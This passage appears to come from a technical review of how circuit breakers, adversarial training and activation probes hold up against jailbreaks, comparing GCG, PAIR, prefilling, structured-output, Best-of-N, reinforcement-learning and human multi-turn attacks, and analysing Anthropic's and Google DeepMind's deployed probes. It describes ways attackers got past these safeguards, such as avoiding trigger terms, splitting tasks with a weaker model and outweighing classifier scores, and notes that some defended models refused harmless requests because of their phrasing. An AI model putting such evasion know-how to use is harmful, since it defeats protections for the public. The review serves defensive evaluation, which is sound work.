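| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 12.5 → 5 | 27.5 → 12.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 12.5 → 2.5 | 40 → 40 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 12.5 → 0 | 40 → 0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 65 → 0 | 90 → 77.5 |
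| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 60 → 0 | 87.5 → 10 |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 10 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training models against disturbances to their embedding vectors also made them more resistant to text attacks. On Gemma 2B, it cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 5%. When they repeated the training without the disturbances, GCG succeeded about as often as it had before training, so the gains didn't come from extra refusal training. An unrestricted embedding-space attack still broke every one of their models, trained or not, so testing with that attack alone would have missed the improvement against GCG.

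PAIR is the exception, and it's the only one of the three attacks that needs nothing but text. It still succeeded on 77.5% of requests to Mistral-7B after CAT, and CAT made no difference to it on Phi-3-Mini. PAIR rewrites the whole request in ordinary language, which may move the input much further than the small disturbances used in training. That wouldn't explain why Zephyr-7B resisted it so well after the same training. Each of the 40 test requests counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise, but the gap between 77.5% and 10% is too large to be noise.

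Some of the improvement also came with a loss of usefulness. After CAT, Phi-3-Mini answered only 65% of 40 harmless requests, down from 97.5%. These requests used the same commanding style as the harmful ones in the training data, and a model may learn to refuse the style. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models, and R2D2, would sometimes refuse a command and then answer a polite version of it, for both harmless and harmful requests. A model that refuses because of phrasing may look strong on a benchmark that always uses the same phrasing, but a customer with no technical skill can get around the refusal by rewording the request.

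They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resisted continuous attacks and how well they resisted GCG. The sample seems to have been small, since the reported p-value, 0.0075, is about what you would get from four models. All of the models were versions of Gemma 2B trained with CAPO. The result compares the attacks' losses, which measure how close each attack came to its target, not how often it obtained a harmful answer. It also covers only GCG, and the table shows that a good result against GCG can tell you little about PAIR.

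### What a correlation tells a provider about its own model

Suppose white-box scores correlate with text-only scores across a group of models. If a provider has one white-box score for a different model, how much does it learn about that model's text-only score?

A correlation between white-box and text-only success rates tells a provider something about how its model ranks against others, if the model resembles those studied, but very little about how often text attacks will succeed. Suppose three models have white-box success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and text success rates of 9%, 6% and 3%. The correlation is perfect, and it remains perfect if a better text attack raises the text rates to 81%, 54% and 27%. The provider of the third model would be right both times that its model was the safest of the three, but it could not tell from the correlation whether attackers succeed on 3% of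 requests or 27%.

With data on the actual text success rates, the provider can estimate a level too, but the estimate will be rough. Say the text success rates in the group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the correlation between prediction and outcome is r, the typical error that remains is

20 × √(1 − r²)

The standard deviation of the prediction error is 12.8 points at the correlation of 0.77 that Che and colleagues got from text attacks alone, and 11.2 points at the 0.83 they got by adding tampering attacks. A model with a predicted text success rate of 15% could easily have a true rate anywhere from almost zero to above 35%. A well-made model could fall at either end of that range, and a provider would want to treat the two cases very differently.

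This calculation assumes that the provider's model belongs to the same group as Che and colleagues' models, which all descend from one open model with 8 billion parameters. They point out that other models may behave differently, and that could include a large commercial model with its own safety training. The correlation may also weaken once a provider starts training its models to do well on the white-box test, because that training can improve the score without improving resistance to text-only attacks. The Mistral results look a bit like this, since training against disturbed vectors helped a great deal against GCG but hardly at all against PAIR.

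White-box scores are probably most useful for comparing versions of the same model. If a provider has five candidates that differ only in how strongly it applied RR, it can use a limited embedding-space attack to decide quickly which ones to put through slower text-only tests.

The provider can also test text-only attacks directly instead of predicting their results. It has its own weights, so it can run a gradient-guided text search on the exact model it serves and then send the resulting strings through its own API, with the usual filters and hidden instructions in place. If a string gets a harmful answer there, a customer who found it could do the same without any special access. The provider learns much less if no string works, because a better search might still succeed. Zou and colleagues' search almost never succeeded on a defended Llama-3 model, but a search with a better objective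 later broke the same model on 23% of requests.

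## Attacks through an API or a chat window

A provider that runs a gradient-guided search on its own model simulates an attacker with more access than any of its customers. Customers have no access to gradients, but many APIs let them control part of the model's answer or see how likely the model was to choose other words. Researchers have used several of these features against circuit breakers, and other researchers have beaten the same defenses with text alone.

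### API features that go beyond text

One such feature is prefilling, which lets an attacker write the opening words of the model's reply. Zou and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic offered it for its Claude models. Providers can restrict or withdraw such features, so customers may not have the same access today.

R2D2, the defense trained against GCG, only partly protected against prefilling. The attack succeeded on 46.9% of requests to the R2D2 version of Mistral-7B, compared with 95.0% for the ordinary model and 4.9% for the model with representation rerouting (RR).

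RR probably has this advantage because it was trained on harmful answers without the requests that led to them, and a prefilled answer looks much the same. It also stopped most forced function calls, which have a similar effect to prefilling.

Structured output gives the customer more control than either. The customer supplies a format that the answer must follow, such as a set of named fields, and at each step the provider's software rules out every token that would break the format. Programs that pass a model's answers on to other programs rely on this. But an attacker can use it to force text of their choice into the answer. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) develop two such attacks and name OpenAI and Google among the companies whose APIs support structured output.

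They tried both attacks on Llama-3-8B with and without RR, using 50 harmful requests and GPT-4o as the judge. For comparison, they ran AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that works only through the prompt. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With RR | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 82 | 6 | 93 |
| Structured output, simpler attack | 84 | 32 | 62 |
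| Structured output, more elaborate attack | 24 | 14 | 42 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo and the simpler attack together | 94 | 78 | 17 |

RR helped a lot against each of the first two attacks alone but very little against both together. With only 50 requests, each one counts for two percentage points, but the gaps between 78% and the other two rates, 6% and 32%, are far too large to be noise.

Zhang and colleagues think the prompt's framing stops the harmful internal state from forming, and the format then commits the model to a harmful answer step by step. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because the state may have formed and RR failed to disrupt it. Comparing the model's activations during successful and failed attacks could show which happened. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the result would weaken the claim that RR is attack-agnostic, which assumes a model has to pass through a recognizable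 harmful state to produce a harmful answer.

We can learn little about RR from the more elaborate attack, because a model as small as Llama-3-8B often couldn't follow it even without a defense. The attack worked far better on stronger models. A better test of RR against it would be useful, because it is also the harder of the two attacks to stop by other means. On three commercial models, an automated check of the requested format cut the simpler attack's average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%. The same kind of check caught only 1.7% of the elaborate attacks.

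Zhang and colleagues ran all the RR tests on their own servers because they had no access to a leading commercial model with circuit breakers. But the attacks don't require access to the model's weights, so a customer could carry them out on any API that offers structured output. RR did little or no harm to honest users of structured output. The model produced about the same share of valid answers with and without RR at three of four difficulty levels. At the hardest level, it produced three more valid answers out of 50 with RR.

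JBShield, which looks for jailbreaks in a model's activations, did much worse. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of one text attack from 65.9% to zero. When Zhang and colleagues delivered the same attack through structured output, it succeeded on 74.1% of requests whether or not JBShield was running. JBShield examines the activations for the prompt, and here the prompt looked harmless. An activation probe that checks every token of the reply, like the one Zou and colleagues built, might have done better, because the harmful text has to appear in the reply.

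### People with a chat window

Human attackers recruited by Li and colleagues succeeded using only conversation. They worked on 240 HarmBench requests and four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. One version used RR, another used latent adversarial training, and the third was Cygnet, the commercial model that combines circuit breakers with other methods. The fourth used DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer and is not a representation-level defense.

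Most of the attackers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. Each had at most 30 minutes per request, and up to three attackers could try each request. If the first got only part of an answer, a second started from scratch, and if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, another attacker tried again. A success counted only if both the human reviewer and GPT-4o accepted it, which lowered the measured success rates. For RR, GPT-4o rejected 11.6% of the answers that people had accepted. Without this filter, the success rate would have been about 58% instead of 51.7%.

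The table compares the human attackers with six automated attacks. The automated column counts a request as broken if any of the six succeeded.

| Defense | Human ASR (%) | Automated ASR (%) | Mean minutes to a success | Estimated minutes of work per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 13.9 | 42 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 10.0 | 17.3 | 27 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | not run | 16.5 | 29 |
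| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 17 |

The results for individual automated attacks are close to those of RR's developers, Zou and colleagues. PAIR succeeded on 5.4% of requests against RR, compared with 7.5% in the developers' tests, and GCG on 2.9%, compared with 2.5%. The developers' numbers were low because their attacks didn't include a skilled person holding a conversation, not because their testing was careless. About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one turn, and Zou and colleagues had claimed robustness only for single-turn conversations.

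That caveat is easy to miss next to the numbers for Cygnet. Zou and colleagues had reported a success rate of 0% under every attack except the embedding-space one, but Li and colleagues got harmful answers from it on 169 of 240 requests. They didn't rerun the automated attacks on Cygnet, and they warn against comparing their rate directly with the earlier ones because their system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) may have differed. But a difference in prompts is unlikely to explain 169 harmful answers.

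Cygnet also did worse than plain RR against human attackers, although it had done better against automated attacks. A company choosing between the two based on automated tests would have picked Cygnet, even though people broke it more often.

#### How much work the defenses caused

The mean times in the table count only successes, and nobody could take longer than 30 minutes, so they are a poor measure of how hard a model was to break. An attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. If each failure cost one person the full 30 minutes, the work per success is roughly

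mean time to a success + 30 × (1 − ASR) / ASR.

For RR, this gives 13.9 + 30 × 0.483/0.517, or about 42 minutes. By this estimate, RR takes the longest of the four to jailbreak, even though its successful jailbreaks were among the quickest. The last column of the table gives all four estimates, which are rough because they ignore second and third attempts and anyone who gave up early.

The attackers' comments help explain why some attempts broke RR quickly while many others failed within the time limit. The attackers found that the model produced gibberish when particular terms came up, and that one such answer spoiled the rest of the conversation, so they had to go back. Once they learned to avoid those terms, they often succeeded. This suggests that RR responds partly to vocabulary, although its developers had hoped that the wording of a request wouldn't matter. A customer's innocent question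 could involve the same terms, and one attacker thought this would frustrate legitimate users.

#### The missing comparison

We can't tell from these results how much any of the defenses helped, because Li and colleagues did not run their human attackers on Llama-3-8B without a defense. If people could have broken the undefended model on 95% of requests, RR would have cut their success rate by 46% and latent adversarial training would have cut it by 21%. If the undefended rate were 75%, RR would have cut it by 31% and latent adversarial training would have done nothing.

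Two observations hint that the undefended rate was high, though neither is a measurement of it. People broke DERTA on 87.9% of requests, even though DERTA is supposed to make the model harder to break. One attacker felt that the model with latent adversarial training was only marginally harder to break than the ordinary Llama 3.

Comparisons between the four defenses are also uncertain. At least six people attacked each one, but the group changed, and people learned as they went. One attacker discovered a tactic that worked very well against latent adversarial training only after finishing with Cygnet, so nobody tried it on Cygnet. The order of the attacks could explain part of the gap between the defenses.

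Li and colleagues warn against treating their study as a direct comparison of human and automated attacks. The human attackers could use several turns and three temperatures, while the automated attacks had a single turn, and two of them used gradients. Human attackers also cost orders of magnitude more, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. The time limit, however, may make the defenses look better than they are, because a real attacker usually wants a few answers, not 240, and can spend days on each.

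#### The unlearned model

The same study tested RMU, the unlearning method, on Llama-3-8B. Li and colleagues turned 43 of the WMDP benchmark's biology questions into open-ended questions, so that nobody could succeed by guessing a letter, and graded the answers by hand. The attackers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to finish within half an hour, so the researchers dropped the time limit and stopped after 240 hours of work in total, about five and a half hours per question.

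Human attackers recovered answers to 11 more of the 43 questions from the RMU model than the six automated attacks combined, a difference of 25.6 percentage points. Their successful attacks took 20.5 minutes on average, longer than for any of the HarmBench defenses, and their success rate was lower than for any of them. The two sets of results aren't comparable, since the questions, time limits and grading all differed. RMU may have been harder to beat, but Li and colleagues suspect that the attackers knew too little biology to ask the right questions. An attacker trained in biology might do better, and providers would worry most about that kind of attacker.

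Still, the attackers recovered some of the knowledge from the RMU model through conversation alone. Fine-tuning the model and removing directions from its activations had already shown that its weights still held the knowledge.

### An attacker trained by trial and error

Skilled human attackers are scarce, so Nasr and colleagues trained a language model to do their work. It generates a prompt, receives the defended model's answer and a score, and tries again. Reinforcement learning makes the attacking model more likely to repeat what scored well. The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against circuit breakers. The researchers checked by hand that the attacks had not merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

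It was also an adaptive attack, because the attacking model received the section of the circuit-breaker paper that explains how the defense works. A customer could do the same, since the paper is public.

According to their appendix, the attacker had 32 sessions of five tries each against the target for each request, or 160 tries in total. The total was higher if training went through the sessions more than once, which the appendix doesn't specify. Either way, the number is modest compared with a standard GCG search, which by the researchers' own account queries its target about 256,000 times to produce one string.

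The score is a bigger obstacle to applying the result to an API. It combined the verdict of HarmBench's classifier with the perplexity of a harmful target text, which measures how improbable that text is under the defended model. An attacker can run the classifier on any answer, but computing the perplexity requires the model's probabilities, which a text-only API doesn't return. By Nasr and colleagues' definitions, the attack therefore belongs to their middle level of access rather than the text-only level.

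Losing the probabilities might hinder the attacker considerably. Early in the attack, when every answer is a refusal or gibberish, the classifier gives them all similar scores, so the attacker has little guidance.

A second attack in the same study suggests that it might not. One language model rewrites earlier attempts, and another grades the target's written answers from 1 to 10. Nasr and colleagues used these grades because they considered log-probabilities unhelpful for guiding the search. They tested the attack on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads on someone else's behalf. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, it succeeded in every scenario, with a median of 13 queries. But they didn't try it on circuit breakers, and planting an instruction is a different task from obtaining a harmful answer.

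Nasr and colleagues explain the failure of circuit breakers by grouping them with defenses that train on known attacks and then fail against new ones. Zou and colleagues had already rejected this description, correctly, because RR trains on harmful answers, not on attacks. The 100% result still stands, but it probably has another cause, such as harmful answers that RR's training set covered poorly.

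Nasr and colleagues recommend searching for new attacks during training and training the model against whatever the search finds. They say this has produced real robustness only against the kinds of attack that the search covers. Latent adversarial training uses this method, with disturbances to the model's activations as the attacks. People in Li and colleagues' study broke it on three quarters of requests. A multi-turn conversation may lie well outside the range of disturbances that the training covered.

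### Trying thousands of times

An attacker who can send enough requests needs neither skill nor the model's output probabilities, only the text of its answers. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that makes random changes to the text of a request, sends the result, and repeats this until an answer counts as harmful or it reaches a set number of tries. With up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 HarmBench requests, the program succeeded on 52% of them against Llama-3-8B with RR and on 94% against an undefended Llama model.

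This is one of the few text-only attacks on RR by outsiders that were also tested on an undefended model. The comparison may not be exact, because the paper calls the undefended model Llama 3 8B in one place and Llama 3.1 8B in another. Taken at face value, the results show that RR cut the attack's success rate by 45%. In the developers' text-only tests, the average reduction was 81%.

You would expect a smaller reduction against a persistent attacker. If a defense lowers the chance that a single try works from 1% to 0.1%, it stops 90% of successes at one try. After 10,000 independent tries, the attacker almost always succeeds either way. The defense still makes the attack take ten times as many tries on average, but the final success rate no longer shows this. For a provider, it would be more useful to know how many tries it took for the undefended model to reach 52% as well.

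Hughes and colleagues also broke Cygnet on 67% of requests, but only after tuning its system prompt. Many APIs let customers write the system prompt, but chat window users usually can't. The two rates therefore don't show that Cygnet is weaker than RR.

People reviewed every answer that the automated judge had flagged, so false alarms should not have inflated these rates much. The researchers set a low bar for success, counting even incomplete answers if they contained relevant information, but they say most of the successful answers were comprehensive.

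#### When another try helps

Repeating a request is useful only if the tries can turn out differently. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the exact success rate for a budget of N tries when a researcher has already collected M answers to a request, k of them harmful:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N answers out of M. With 100 stored answers, 5 of them harmful, an attacker who gets 10 of them has a 42% chance of at least one success. The paper points out that this describes a real attacker only if the 100 answers came from different tries, with the variation coming from the prompt or from randomness in the model or its defense. If the prompt never changes and the model always gives the same answer to it, either none or all of the 100 answers are harmful, and further tries add nothing.

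Because a model's outputs are random, an attacker can sometimes get a harmful answer just by repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues sent each request to small open models 100 times, unchanged and at an ordinary temperature. They got at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to the stricter of two judges. For GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues found that altering the prompt was far more effective than repeating it. They succeeded on 56% of requests with 500 altered versions of each, 22 times the rate with 500 unchanged copies.

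Setting the temperature to zero would therefore stop an attacker who keeps resending the same text, but not one who varies it. Limiting the number of queries, or filtering out an odd request that arrives thousands of times, would probably do more. Hughes and colleagues faced no such measures in their tests on RR. An attacker can still succeed with fewer tries and little money, though. A run on GPT-4o with 100 tries per harmful request cost $9 and succeeded on half of the requests.

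Prompts found in this way are unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. This hardly matters to someone who wants one answer, since five tries are enough on average. But one recorded success shows that a harmful answer is possible, not that it is likely.

#### Does every request fail eventually?

Against RR, 48% of the requests survived 10,000 tries. Whether they would survive 100,000 depends on how the success rate grows, and researchers disagree about that. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law:

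−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each model. The left side shrinks toward zero as N grows, so the curve approaches a success rate of 100%. Using only the first 1,000 tries, they predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average. They suggest that the attack may eventually succeed on any request, but add that checking this would require many more tries.

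*Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success does not follow a fixed power law. It attributes this to researchers fitting their curves to a limited set of requests, where the hardest ones determine the success rate at large N. Most of its 400 requests succeeded within about 10,000 tries, and the budget did not allow enough further tries to settle the rest. Extending RR's curve beyond 10,000 tries would therefore be risky. The remaining requests might succeed after only a few thousand more, or they might cover harms that RR suppresses so well that further tries would be pointless.

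### Public competitions

Competitions combine the skill of human attackers with many attempts. Nasr and colleagues ran one with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. It covered prompt injection and did not include circuit breakers, so it provides no direct evidence about them, but it does show what competitions can and can't measure.

The researchers could compare people with their automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 queries each. Much of that difference comes from the number of people who took part. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

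The organizers also ran the same challenge with and without each defense they tested, and didn't tell the participants. Li and colleagues' study lacked this setup. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, a defense called MELON, which watches for suspicious tool use, cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. MELON failed by the strictest standard, because someone got through, but an attacker needed far more submissions per success.

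In other comparisons, attacks succeeded more often against the defended version. The success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9.3% without a detector called PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. The detector probably didn't help the attackers that much. Participants chose which challenges to enter and how often to submit, so the people who attacked the defended version may have been more skilled, or one person may have sent many variants of a prompt that worked. To measure a defense's effect, the organizers would need an undefended version for comparison, and they would also have to assign people to the two versions at random or have the same people attack both in a random order.

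### Which failures needed no white-box access

People broke RR, latent adversarial training and Cygnet with only the access a chat window gives. Best-of-N, a program that sends altered text, broke RR, and it also broke Cygnet when given control of the system prompt. None of these attackers had access to weights, activations or gradients. Their results show that a customer can get harmful answers past these defenses, even without the evidence from the embedding-space attack.

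Attacks through structured output also work without white-box access, though they need a particular API feature. Of the results here, only the reinforcement-learning attack doesn't carry over directly to a text-only API, because its score used the model's probabilities. A provider that withholds probabilities deprives such an attacker of useful information, but given the other attacks, it has little reason to think this would be enough.

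The white-box tests underestimated RR's effect against attackers who can only send text. The unrestricted embedding-space attack reached 100% on every model, defended or not, which makes RR look worthless. But when attacks were limited to text, RR stopped almost all of AutoDAN-Turbo's successes and nearly half of Best-of-N's. Its effect on skilled human attackers could be anywhere from modest to large. Measuring it would require another round of Li and colleagues' experiment, with the same people attacking Llama-3-8B without RR.

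## Representation-level methods in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say they protect public models with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind Google DeepMind's. Anthropic confirms in two system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, that probes were screening traffic in the summer of 2026.

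Unlike a probe, representation rerouting (RR) changes how the model computes its answers. None of the safeguards described in these papers and system cards involves training a deployed model with rerouting. Cunningham and colleagues mention circuit breakers, which they call short-circuiting, only as related research. A frontier developer may still use rerouting without saying so, since companies publish little about how they train their models. Cygnet is a commercial model with circuit breakers, but it is small, built on Llama-3-8B, and people using a chat window broke it on most requests.

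OpenAI also screens traffic in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the first is a fast classifier that detects the topic of a conversation. They don't say whether this classifier reads activations.

### Anthropic's probe

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced Anthropic's first system, which read only text. One classifier checked what the user sent and another checked what the model wrote. Attackers got past it by making the request and the reply each look harmless on its own. Anthropic then built an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every reply.

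The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that Claude already computes. It multiplies each activation, from every layer, by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score for each token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

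The probe scores the exchange while Claude is still writing. If the score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks anything above zero (the paper doesn't give the real threshold). If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks it. An attacker who lowers the classifier's score to −3 gets a final score of −0.25 and gets through. So the probe's score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score, but not a strongly negative one.

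In Zou and colleagues' original experiment, a flag from the probe ended the reply. In this system, a flag only sends the exchange to a second stage for closer examination, so many more false alarms are acceptable. During a month of testing on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, the second stage would examine 55,000 and clear all but about 500.

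#### Training a probe to judge unfinished replies

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score a reply before it is complete. Harmful exchanges often begin with the same words as harmless ones, so ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm on the shared opening, even though that opening is harmless.

Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't condemn an exchange. They then give each position in the text a different weight in training:

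weight = exp(score at this position) / sum of exp(score) over all positions

If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, the third gets almost 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no increase in loss. In a harmless exchange, most of the weight falls on the position that looked most suspicious, so training penalizes false alarms most heavily.

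The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the Haiku classifier, which takes much more compute, and the two together did better than either alone. But nobody had designed these attacks to fool this probe. The researchers also used the same test data to choose the weights for combining the two classifiers, which may slightly overstate how well the combination works.

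Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that a model's internal representations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. This is plausible when attackers can only send text, but it doesn't hold for probes in general, because attackers with access to gradients have beaten activation-based detectors by optimizing against them.

#### What the red-teaming found

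Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The test used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table compares four systems. Compute is the amount of computation the safeguards use relative to the older design with separate input and output classifiers.

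| System | Compute (%) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 |

Red-teamers attacked the final system for about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took them 30 hours. No attack got detailed answers to all eight questions.

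Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first system.

The improvement in robustness is much less certain, because it rests on a single vulnerability. If the final system were no better than the two text classifiers in sequence, you would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and there would be a 48% chance of finding one or none. At the oldest system's rate, the chance would still be about 12%. These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't, since one person may send thousands of variations on an idea. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties along the way. It's safer to conclude that the probe let the system run with far less computation without making it noticeably less robust.

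The definition of a vulnerability is also strict. An attack that answers five of the eight questions doesn't count, although it would satisfy someone who needs only one answer. The rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries therefore can't be compared with the attack success rates for circuit breakers, which count single harmful answers.

A system can have a universal jailbreak even if nobody in a bounty program finds it. Nobody in the program found one for the two text classifiers in sequence either, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in 2026 that it had got past leading developers' deployed safeguards.

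Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries and as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The paper measured the share of all traffic that the system flagged, and some of that traffic may have been harmful, so the rate of mistaken refusals could be lower. But the paper's own version of the older design refused 0.073%, and the drop from that rate is only about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

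### Google DeepMind's probes

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the user's prompt, including earlier turns of a conversation, at a single layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't read the reply as the model writes it. Structured output defeated JBShield, another detector that reads the prompt, and could cause problems for these probes too, but the paper doesn't test this.

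Cyberattacks are hard for any classifier to detect because a request to find a weakness in code may come from an attacker or from the programmer who has to fix it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, describes cyberattacks as a harder area than the one Anthropic tested.

Long prompts cause another problem. The simplest probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, and a Gemini prompt can contain about a million tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1, the average is still about −1, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead would catch it, but then any single token in a long harmless prompt could trigger a false alarm. One probe of that kind flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

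The researchers chose a compromise that averages scores over a sliding window of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens the probe rates as important, and then takes the highest average. The table compares its error rates, in percent, with those of the simple averaging probe and of Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a separate classifier with written instructions.

| Test prompts | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
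|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Long coding requests | 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Short questions about security | 11.41 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| *Attacks missed* | | | |
| Short, undisguised | 13.69 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Hidden in long prompts | 99.13 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
| Spread over several turns | 63.32 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48 | 2.41 | 8.74 |
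| Disguised as stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.56 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

The new design nearly solved the problem of long prompts, although the researchers had trained the probe only on short ones. Multi-turn attacks and stories remained difficult, and these are the attacks that a customer with text-only access can most easily attempt. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

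As in Anthropic's system, the probe works best alongside a language model. Kramár and colleagues use the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and send only the prompts in between to Gemini. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone. A cheaper setting still made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap for many of the options compared. The overall error measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare, so a provider more worried about missed attacks might choose a different probe.

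The researchers say their findings informed the probes Google DeepMind has put into the public version of Gemini. They don't say which design the company deployed, what happens when a probe fires, or how often it fires on real traffic. The numbers in the table are the best public evidence on these probes, but they come from laboratory tests, and the paper's main results include no human red-teaming.

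### Probes in Anthropic's 2026 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the same arrangement for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic and passes what it flags to a trained language model, and the two verdicts together determine whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, also describes it. The two models have the same weights, but Fable 5.1 is open to the public and has stricter safeguards, while Mythos 5.1 is for vetted customers.

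On most interfaces, a flagged request to Fable 5.1 goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, the safeguards fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. With this fallback, a false alarm does less harm to an honest customer, who still gets an answer, and the probe only has to stop an attacker from getting more help than Opus 4.8 would give.

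Contractors tried to break both models' safeguards using the access a customer would have.

- On Opus 5, Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the test tasks, with prompting that Anthropic doesn't expect to work on others. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also completed none, with 150 attempts per task.
- On Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts without obtaining anything it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions.

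Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions on Fable 5.1 by having a weaker model do part of the work. Fable 5.1 supplied only help that Anthropic's policy allows, such as explanations and small programs, and was never given the overall goal. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1. That may be right, but the card doesn't report a test of the same people trying the same tasks with the weaker model alone.

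These tests also can't show how much the probe contributed, because the testers faced the model's own refusals, the probe and the language-model classifier all at once. Anthropic could measure the combined effect of the outer safeguards by having the same people attack Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards off, because it has the same weights. The results of switching off only the probe would be harder to interpret, because the probe determines what the language-model classifier sees.

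### What a provider can add

An API provider controls the system around the model, including any probe. Customers see at most that the system blocked a request, so they can't optimize directly against the probe's score. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without the probe, read the probe's scores or compute gradients through it.

Attackers can use visible blocks to learn what a system detects. In Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker learned which of its requests had been blocked and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Anthropic reports that this attacker, which had 400 calls per task, had a very low success rate against Opus 5. An attacker who could make more calls would have more chances to learn what the system blocks.

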